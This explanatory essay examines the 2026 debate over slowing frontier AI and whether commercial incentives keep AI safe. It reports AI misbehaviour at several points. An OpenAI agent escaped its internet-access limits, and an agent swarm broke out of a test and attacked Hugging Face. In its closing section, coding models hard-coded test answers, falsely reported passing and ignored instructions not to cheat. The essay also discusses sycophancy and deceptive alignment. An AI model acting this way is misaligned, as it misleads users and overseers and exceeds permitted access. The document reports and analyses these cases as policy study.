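# Whether frontier AI development should slow, and the argument that commercial incentives already favour useful tools

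## What would it mean to slow frontier AI, and who disagrees about it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developers that train these models include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, backed him. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, replied that the industry needs no joint slowdown, because customers will not use AI that disobeys them and because developers are liable for harm. President Trump had already refused any slowdown.

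People who argue about slowing frontier AI do not all mean the same thing by it. A developer can slow down at several points between the first training run and the sale of a product, and it can do so alone, together with its rivals, or because a law requires it.

### How developers make and sell a frontier model

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which software gradually adjusts the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. The model develops general abilities this way, including language, factual knowledge and programming. Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

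Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and, increasingly, into an agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent might find a fault in a company's software, write the repair and install it. A tool produces an answer or does a bounded task and leaves further action to a person. The same model can serve as either, depending on the software around it and the permissions it is given.

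Staff and outside evaluators then test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for misbehaviour. The developer's own engineers often start using the unreleased model before testing ends, for code and experiments that include work on the next model. At release, the developer sells access, by subscription or by volume of use, or publishes the trained model for anyone to run.

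In 2026 developers held back at nearly all of these points. Meta delayed the release of Muse, its AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). The US government also intervened at release. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in a training task got round the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, lists this as one of several breaches. Anthropic put off pretraining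 its next flagship model from November to January, though UA.News notes that its smaller-scale research continued.

A developer that delays only a model's release can keep training it and using it internally, so capability keeps rising. Delaying pretraining postpones the capability itself. The difference grows if developers are engaged in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same, because that work happens inside the company. The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) reports that Amodei has proposed slowing this internal use with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor.

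### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says explicitly that training would continue. Developers would take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

A pause is a temporary stop to training, internal use or release. One developer can pause alone, but it would lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would be better off if all held back, yet each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. A pause by all developers would remove the competitive disadvantage, but only if rivals, and probably rival states, could agree on it and check that nobody cheated.

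A ban is a lasting legal prohibition. Its supporters want to ban only superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. Only the reason about authoritarian states depends on who else stops. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would still refuse, his argument depends on the claim that developers can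 build AI safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it.

The time gained by pacing would go largely to work on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals intended for it. Those goals may be the user's, the developer's or society's, and the parties to this dispute do not always mean the same ones. Zuckerberg wrote of agents "misaligned with them", meaning the users. Amodei's main example is a group of agents that attacked targets their developer had never asked them to attack. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server on its user's orders is aligned with the user but not with society. The harm to the stranger is an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Being useful, doing what the user wants, harming nobody else and staying under the developer's control are different properties of an AI system, and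 none of them guarantees another.

Competition can make AI developers more or less careful about safety. In a race to the bottom, each cuts safety work because its rivals might. In a race to the top, developers copy each other's safety practices to win customers, staff or reputation. In Amodei's best example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take an interest in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but the mechanism is close to the one Zuckerberg describes, with recruits in place of customers. Amodei calls such effects "very strong". Both men believe that market-like pressure encourages safety, but they disagree about whether it is enough.

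### From the 2023 letter to the employees' letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk was among the signers. The leading developers did not stop. In 2025 the institute called for a moratorium on superintelligence and gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

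Amodei now supports slowing down but still thinks the 2023 request "made little sense" at the time. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are rich material for such research. His argument concerns research on the models themselves, so it has less force against using the time to build institutions. The lack of institutions was the complaint in the next letter.

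On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatures from staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Simon Willison puts the count at 1,324 on his weblog, and the signers he names include Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now of Safe Superintelligence. The signers worried about recursive self-improvement under intense competitive pressure. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

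The open letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they called for neither a stop nor a pause, and summarises their argument as being that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, likewise reads the letter as a request for mechanisms to use later. Someone could sign it and still agree with Zuckerberg that no slowdown was necessary in 2026. Altman went a little further the next day, saying he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios.

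### September 2026

Two developments over the summer moved Amodei from wanting the tools for a slowdown to wanting the slowdown itself. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In his essay of 12 September, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as that one, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, though he doesn't estimate by how much. He set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each developer, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

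Elon Musk and Sam Altman both supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). According to Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it as well, and Altman promised that OpenAI too would admit independent evaluators.

Trump immediately rejected a slowdown, telling reporters at his Doonbeg resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He pushed back again on 14 September, for the third time in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his stance to competition with China, saying he believes regulation could lose the United States its lead in AI.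 Romero quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Trump also claimed that his government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over developers. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) said it was unclear which rules he meant. He may have meant the export controls that had taken Anthropic's models off the market that summer. Those controls suggest that his administration would slow a particular release while refusing to slow the industry.

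The argument continued on 15 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, where chief executive Marc Benioff interviewed the rivals. Amodei compared AI with the car industry, saying that when another manufacturer has an accident, the responsible course is to examine one's own record. He added that even if the technology stopped advancing that day, companies would be using perhaps 5 or 10% of its possible value. This implies that slower progress at the frontier need not deprive customers of useful products.

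At the same event, Altman called it dangerous for a developer to say it will slow only if its rivals do, according to Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). On that point, his view was closer to Zuckerberg's than to that of the July letter's signers.

Jensen Huang, who spoke after Amodei, heads Nvidia, which makes the chips that developers use for training. He advised companies to "run as fast as you can", but added that a company that feels out of control, or doubts that its product will be safe, should "take a pause and make sure you get it right" (TechRadar, *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'*, 2026). The press mostly reported only the advice to run fast. Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He said safety is "job one" but is an engineering problem. A company must build proper test environments, test its products, and not release a product if it lacks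 confidence in its function, capability or safety. According to UDN's *AI發展太快？*, he said that market mechanisms for this already exist and that each company should decide for itself. "We don't need any new laws," he told the audience (Stanciuc, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026).

Huang therefore accepts a pause that one developer chooses for itself and rejects any pause imposed by law or agreement. Later, on CNBC, he dismissed exempting developers from antitrust law so that they could coordinate on safety, according to the Russian report *«Нам не нужны новые законы»* (2026). Amodei thinks some forms of coordination need that kind of help from government. By 18 September Huang was telling CBS News, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), that the work should go ahead "as fast as we can", and he put the risk of AI ending the world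 by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argues that his position has hardened since August. The change is smaller than that headline suggests, since Huang had repeated the proviso at Dreamforce three days earlier. He also said in the CBS interview that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* (2026).

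Zuckerberg published his post on the same day as the conference. He wrote that every developer has both the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and he offered the Muse delay as proof that a company will do so without waiting for others. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places his position near Huang's. He was closer to Amodei in endorsing independent evaluators and in urging other developers to follow Meta in committing most of their computing power to products for people rather than to a race towards recursive self-improvement. Paying customers demand neither, so the safeguards he supports go beyond what his argument from incentives covers.

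### November 2026 and the question of motive

Trump's government made some concessions later in September. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and agreed an accord with developers. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. On 30 November he published his second essay, which outlines federal legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he replies directly to the case for incentives, writing that liability should stay in full force but cannot ensure safety alone, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

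Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued their own statement proposing limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which developers would relax as confidence in safety methods grew. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Webtekno points out that they did not mention government or say how the limits would be enforced. Casar replied to Amodei that blog posts are nice but laws are better, and pointed to the bill he and Sanders had introduced in September. Sanders had explained that bill by saying that a driver racing towards a cliff brakes rather than merely easing off the accelerator.

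Other critics, from opposite camps, distrust the people making the proposals more than the proposals themselves. Vice President JD Vance said that developers begging for regulation felt to him like a "Trojan horse". In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) looks to the cost of the race to explain the developers' position. Some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, which raised $81.3 billion on 19 November. From the other side, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI suspects that Anthropic wants to race with as little oversight as possible. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and narrowed the government's power to block dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting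 group, fear "safety-washing", in which developers carry on as dangerously as before but with an official stamp of approval.

Bullock's evidence is the most useful of these because it concerns conduct, and Anthropic could refute it by backing a strong bill, as he invites it to do. Suspicion of motive alone is weak evidence. Romero thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and notes that he was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Every party also has a commercial interest. Huang would sell fewer chips if his customers slowed down, Meta has an agent on the market, and a slowdown might benefit the two companies that lead the frontier.

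| Position | Who holds it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives suffice | Mark Zuckerberg | Customers reject misaligned agents and developers are liable for harm, so each developer will set a safe pace |
| Run fast | Jensen Huang | Safety is an engineering problem for each company, which can pause by itself if it must |
| Keep national leadership | Donald Trump | The United States is competing with China, and whoever wins in AI wins |
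| Pace | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | Capability is growing faster than the ability to understand and control it |
| Ban | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | People could not control superintelligent AI, and slowing down does not change that |
| Distrust the developers | JD Vance; Charlie Bullock; Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield | Developers may shape the rules to suit themselves (Vance, Bullock) or use them as cover for racing on (Bullock, Westover and Sheffield) |

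## What is the argument that commercial incentives already make AI useful and safe?

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that putting advanced AI in everyone's hands will keep it safe. On 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) answered Amodei in a short post on X, arguing that customers and liability give a developer reason to want its AI to obey its users. The earlier essay tries to explain what protects everybody else.

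### The argument in the post

The post's reasoning has six steps:

1. People will not want to use agents that are misaligned with them or that do not do what they ask.
2. Trust and alignment are therefore becoming the capabilities that most distinguish one agent or model from another.
3. A developer that does not focus on alignment will fall behind.
4. A developer also faces significant liability if its models cause harm.
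5. Each developer can act on its own to train its models safely.
6. So each developer will slow down by itself when safety requires it, and the industry needs no joint slowdown.

Zuckerberg states the premises almost in these words, but he never says outright that a joint slowdown is unnecessary. Reporters inferred that. The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, a Reuters report, describes him as appearing to break with the calls for coordination. Mathur takes him to mean that developers should slow down when safety requires it, without waiting for a pact. The reading is fair, given how he used the Muse delay.

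People who favour pacing usually assume that capability and alignment compete for a developer's time and money, so a developer under pressure will skimp on alignment. Zuckerberg replies that alignment is itself a capability that customers pay for. Suppose two companies sell agents that manage household finances, and one agent finds slightly larger savings but sometimes moves money without being told to. Few households would keep it, so its maker would have to fix it or lose them to the other company. In such a market, a developer that presses on with an unreliable agent does worse than one that stops to fix it, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears and nobody has to negotiate a treaty or check for cheating.

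Commercial incentives favour delaying a release only if a faulty product would cost the developer more, in lost customers and damages, than arriving late would. The Meta essay gives reasons to think that arriving late is expensive. Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history, and says that competitors copy innovations within months, that people always want the most advanced models they can get for their money, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If so, trust cannot be all that decides which developer wins. Zuckerberg could answer that trustworthiness is part of what makes a model advanced, but that answer would need evidence of how much customers value it.

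In the essay, the right amount of caution also depends on rivals. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could give foreign developers the lead, and he is more willing to accept delay when the American lead is longer. He is writing about government policy, but a developer that decides alone when to release faces the same calculation about its rivals.

Within his own company, Zuckerberg relies on oversight as well as incentives. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. He says he does not want anyone, including himself, to be the sole decision-maker.

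### What would mass adoption prove?

Zuckerberg complains in the essay that most developers use alignment to impose a central set of values. His example is a model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school because it treated standardised testing as unethical. He wants each agent to share its user's goals and values, within legal and safety limits.

He then goes further than the post, arguing that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He reasons that people will not adopt agents they do not trust with private details and important tasks, and will not trust agents that act against their interests.

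The inference is logically valid. If billions of people would adopt only aligned agents, then adoption by billions shows that the agents are aligned. Similarly, if nobody would board planes that crashed often, busy airports would show that planes rarely crash. This works for planes because crashes are public and most people can refuse to fly. For agents, it works only if users can tell when an agent is acting against them and have no strong reason to use an agent they don't trust.

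Users notice some misalignment easily, as when the model refused the request for a school letter, but other failures are harder to see. Zuckerberg's agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends and orders the ingredients. If an agent like that favoured a more expensive shop because the shop paid the agent's maker a commission, the family would see only that the ingredients had arrived. Somebody who could compare thousands of households' orders might find the pattern, but Zuckerberg also plans a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. People may trust an agent more because of this privacy, even though it may make the agent's faults harder to find.

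Zuckerberg expects scrutiny by many people to help. He says open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its weaknesses. But serious faults can go undiscovered for a long time even in widely used software. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including some decades-old flaws that millions of people had overlooked.

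People also adopt products for reasons other than trust. They may use an agent because it is free, because it came with their phone or because their employer requires it. Zuckerberg himself promises free versions for billions of people.

Meta's own social networks are the obvious precedent. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, calls them hugely profitable but "more tolerated than they are admired". The Standard reported that, weeks before the September post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits in which US states alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and a settlement is not a finding against it. But after years of use by billions of people, it was still disputed whether the apps served their users' interests.

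Even if users could detect misalignment and chose agents only on trust, the inference would apply to a world after mass adoption. Agents released before then could still be badly misaligned, and Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months concerns that period.

### The superintelligent lawyer and the balance of power

An agent that is perfectly aligned with its user may still harm other people, and Zuckerberg does not expect alignment to prevent this. He argues that people want incompatible things, so no single AI could be benevolent to everyone. He wants safety to come from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check each other.

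He explains the idea with a thought experiment. A litigant who was alone in having a superintelligent lawyer could win cases that they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. He applies the same reasoning to computer security. If only one person had a superintelligent AI for hacking, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses.

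Zuckerberg needs the balance-of-power argument to cover harm to third parties, because a customer has little reason to abandon an agent that harms a stranger on the customer's behalf. In his scheme, the stranger has an agent too, and the police, the armed forces and other defenders have more computing power, so they can get more intelligence out of the same models. He would also have developers provide the government with engineers and early versions of new models still in training, so that it could repair critical systems in time. None of this depends on what the attacker's developer wants or fears, so the argument is separate from the one about customers and could fail even if customers behaved as the post predicts.

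The lawyer example works because a court hears both sides and applies the same rules to each before deciding. A hacker gives no notice, so the defender has to find and patch the weakness before the attack. Zuckerberg predicts that superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. That would favour defenders, but it does not protect anyone yet. He also cites Hugging Face's use of openly available models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. This supports his claim that open models help defenders, though in that case they helped after the break-in.

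A balance of power also requires roughly equal access. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* objects that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and 33% of the world's people have no internet access, apart from the cost of running an agent. Zuckerberg's answer is to offer free versions and sell extra computing power through an auction. But if more computing power lets defenders outthink attackers, as he says, it will also let a rich litigant's lawyer outthink a poor one's. The lawyer example is also hard to reconcile with his claim about adoption, because anyone whose opponent had a superintelligent lawyer would need one, whether or not they trusted it.

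Platformer also objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that society cannot correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. He does discuss biological risk, noting that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem by doing so. He proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments, and he would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. The last step is the weak one because the first harmful example could be an engineered pandemic.

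Zuckerberg also relies on the balance of power to keep AI itself in check, since many agents with different owners and goals would compete. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July cooperated, but they all came from one developer, and Zuckerberg wants several developers whose models have different values. He accepts that self-improving AI is a harder case and says developers should coordinate on it if they see signs of harmful behaviour.

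### A version from outside the AI companies

People who do not sell AI have made a more cautious case for incentives. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made theirs in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people to spend a growing share of their work specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. They predict that market forces will drive most of this change, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They add that regulation "can and should" strengthen both organisations' ability to keep people in control and the need to do so.

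Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation gives AI consequential work only after it has performed reliably at less critical work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and it would never reach a more important job. An organisation that runs trials and keeps records is more likely to detect misbehaviour than a family using AI to order groceries. It can also use an imperfectly aligned AI safely by restricting its access, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. Zuckerberg's argument relies mainly on alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor's relies mainly on control.

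Such trials would not catch deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears aligned during testing or early use and turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem that developers can address, partly by using AI to detect it.

They are also more specific than Zuckerberg about when incentives fail. They write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list the American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries, as well as mining and early aviation. Companies in these industries could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and consumers found safety hard to judge. The races ended when regulation made companies bear those costs, so passengers' reluctance to board dangerous planes was evidently not enough by itself.

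Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of incentives that worked. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry in safety. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the more aggressive Cruise was about to close. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes, though their sample is small, with Tesla the only other company. They also say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. Companies were therefore answering to regulators as well as customers. They say incentives did not work for social media because researchers could not easily trace harm to a particular product and companies suffered less damage to their reputations.

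Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of this view in September 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published the day before Zuckerberg's post, they write that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. They judge that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have used these methods and had commercial reasons to avoid such an incident, but it did not use them. This counts against the argument from incentives more than a gap in scientific knowledge would.

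Kapoor and Narayanan still hold to their framework. They argue that the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and that the public reaction was fierce. That gives companies a chance to respond to the kind of pressure Zuckerberg relies on. But Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how companies govern themselves, which they describe as a key way to pace frontier development. In July, Narayanan's conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) had already limited the framework to a world without a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

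Among technologists, Jensen Huang comes closest to Zuckerberg's conclusion, though he relies more on companies' engineering and less on customers punishing unsafe products.

A person can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and still distrust the market. One writer in the magazine Persuasion calls the fear of runaway superintelligence a fantasy, but opposes leaving development to commercial ventures "driven by profit" and favours government-mandated standards. The other Persuasion article, on recklessness, describes "a broken incentive structure" that rewards progress now and leaves the consequences for later. It cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public and share it with chosen partners. Zuckerberg could cite the same decision as an example of a company restraining itself, but the article objects that Anthropic alone decided whether to build the model and how to contain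 it, and that unauthorised users gained access within weeks.

### Four properties that "safe" can mean

A useful AI does work that someone values. An AI aligned with its user pursues that user's goals. A harmless AI imposes no serious cost on anyone else. A controllable AI stays within the limits its developer sets, and the developer can correct or stop it. Zuckerberg's premises support some of these properties much more strongly than others.

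| Property | What supports it in Zuckerberg's argument | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Customers choose AI that does what they ask | Very little, since customers can judge most results for themselves |
| Aligned with the user | Users reject agents they do not trust, so a developer that neglects alignment falls behind | Whether users notice misalignment, and whether developers repair it when they do |
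| Harmless to others | Developers are liable for harm, and a balance of power protects potential victims | Whether developers really pay for harm to strangers, and whether defenders keep up with attackers |
| Controllable by the developer | Only indirect support: losing control could cost a developer customers and damages | Whether that prospect changes what developers do before a product has any customers |

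Better alignment with users can even make AI more harmful to others. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a criminal who uses AI to collect personal details that a company's employees have posted online, then to write persuasive emails to those employees. Each task is harmless by itself, and the model has no information showing whether the emails are for marketing or fraud. The AI is useful and does exactly what its user wants, but the employees and their company are harmed.

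That cost is an externality, an idea that The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026) traces to the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou and to factories whose smoke drifted over neighbouring homes. A factory's satisfied customers had no reason to make it reduce its smoke, and satisfied users of AI agents likewise have no reason to make the company protect strangers. Liability can give the company a reason by making it pay for the harm. The post's case that strangers will be protected therefore depends almost entirely on one sentence about liability.

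Controllability has the weakest support, partly because Zuckerberg does not want developers to have too much control. He defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, "not ours", and he thinks the most dangerous case is a developer keeping a powerful model to itself. On the day he published the essay, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open-source model that can run on a personal computer (Fortune, 2026). A developer cannot recall or correct a copy that someone else runs at home. Zuckerberg accepts that loss of control to prevent a concentration of power. Amodei, by contrast, argues for pacing because he worries that developers are already losing control of the models they keep to themselves.

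Even if every premise is true, separate evidence is needed to conclude that each developer will slow down on its own. A developer may want customers' trust and fear lawsuits, but still expect to gain more by releasing first. The only way to tell which incentive is stronger is to see what the developer does when caution would cost it a lot of money.

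## Do customers get developers to fix AI that misbehaves?

Zuckerberg's claim that a developer who neglects alignment will fall behind relies on an ordinary commercial process. Customers notice that a product misbehaves, then complain or move to a rival. The developer sees the complaints or lost sales, then finds and fixes the cause before more customers leave. Nobody has to write a rule, and customers don't need to understand how the model works.

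Customer pressure does not get a fault fixed if customers do not notice it. Even customers who notice may stay, because every rival's model has the same fault or because they enjoy the misbehaviour, and the pressure may then fail too.

### Faults that customers see, miss or enjoy

Customers see some faults as soon as they use a product, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder or a website crashing because of code a model wrote. They can show the developer what happened and try the same task on a rival's model.

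Other faults stay hidden even from someone who has used the product for years. Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a common example, because the driver can tell that the car now runs but not whether the part needed replacing. Advice from AI is often a credence good too. Someone who ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice will never learn how the friendship would have gone otherwise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, point out that questions about personal life have no agreed right answer. Users and developers therefore find it hard to tell from a single reply whether a model is giving honest advice or flattery.

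Customers enjoy some faults in AI models. The best-studied is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its users, flatter them or take their side when it should not. A founder who shows a weak business plan to a sycophantic chatbot gets praise that hurts the business, but may still come back the next day for help with the marketing budget, so the developer keeps a customer.

Some customers can spot faults that others miss. For example, an experienced programmer who reads every line of code a model writes will catch a shortcut that a beginner would overlook.

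### What a fault costs the developer

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and a repair costs $50 million. If it cares only about this year's revenue, it will repair a fault when

R × (n × l − g) > C

where R is revenue, n is the share of customers who notice the fault, l is the share of those who leave because of it, g is the extra revenue that the fault brings in, as a share of R, and C is the cost of the repair. The figures below are invented.

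| Fault | Who notices and leaves | Effect of the fault on revenue | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20% notice, a quarter of them leave | Loses $500 million | Repairs it |
| Rarely noticed | 0.1% notice, a quarter of them leave | Loses $2.5 million | Leaves it |
| Enjoyed | Nobody leaves, and revenue rises by 1% | Gains $100 million | Leaves it, since a repair would cost $150 million in all |

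If a quarter of the customers who notice a fault leave, fixing it becomes profitable once 2% of customers notice. If the fault also raises revenue by 1%, the threshold rises to 6%. Neither threshold depends on how much harm the fault does. A fault that bankrupts one customer in a thousand costs the developer the same as one that annoys one in a thousand, as long as the same number of those customers leave.

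Real developers have more reasons to repair faults than this example includes. A repair lasts longer than a year, one large corporate customer may be worth more than a million casual users, and a newspaper story can quickly make a rare fault widely known. But the example also assumes that unhappy customers have a better product to switch to. When all the leading models share a fault, few customers will leave because of it, so each developer has less reason to fix it.

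### Coding models that cheated on tests

Customer pressure has the best chance of working in programming, because professional buyers can check much of what they get. They can catch reward hacking, for example, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job the score was supposed to measure. Programmers usually check code by running automatic tests. A model can pass these tests by writing code that returns the answer each one expects, but that code may fail in cases the tests did not cover.

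Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic sold in 2025, often hard-coded the answers that tests expected. The system card, or safety report, for its successors, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, includes an example. Researchers asked Sonnet 3.7 for a function to calculate integrals, and planted an error in one of the four tests so that no honest solution could pass them all. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct solution, failed the faulty test, and then added lines that returned the expected answers to all four. It reported that every test passed and listed the special cases among the function's features. When the researchers told it never to hard-code answers, it still did so for the faulty test. Given the same instruction, Opus 4 kept the honest solution and explained that the test was wrong.

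Anthropic measured how often each model cheated:

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult coding problems, judged by an automatic classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same problems, judged by tests the model could not see | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, with no warning against cheating | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80% | 19% | 7% |

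The first two rows probably exaggerate the improvement, because Anthropic chose problems that Sonnet 3.7 tended to game. The impossible tasks imitate real customer requests, and on these the new models still cheated half the time unless someone told them not to. The most valuable change for customers was that instructions not to cheat now worked.

This is roughly what Zuckerberg's argument predicts, but it does not show that customers caused the improvement. Anthropic had noticed the habit in its own evaluations of Sonnet 3.7, and a developer that wanted honest models for research reasons would have worked on it anyway. Complaints and internal testing both gave Anthropic reason to fix the habit, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

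Progress since then has been uneven. *Reward Hacking*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's later tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%. These problems may differ from those used in 2025, so comparing these results with the 2025 figures doesn't establish a trend. Still, more than a year after Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's best models cheated on over a third of such problems when it wasn't told not to.

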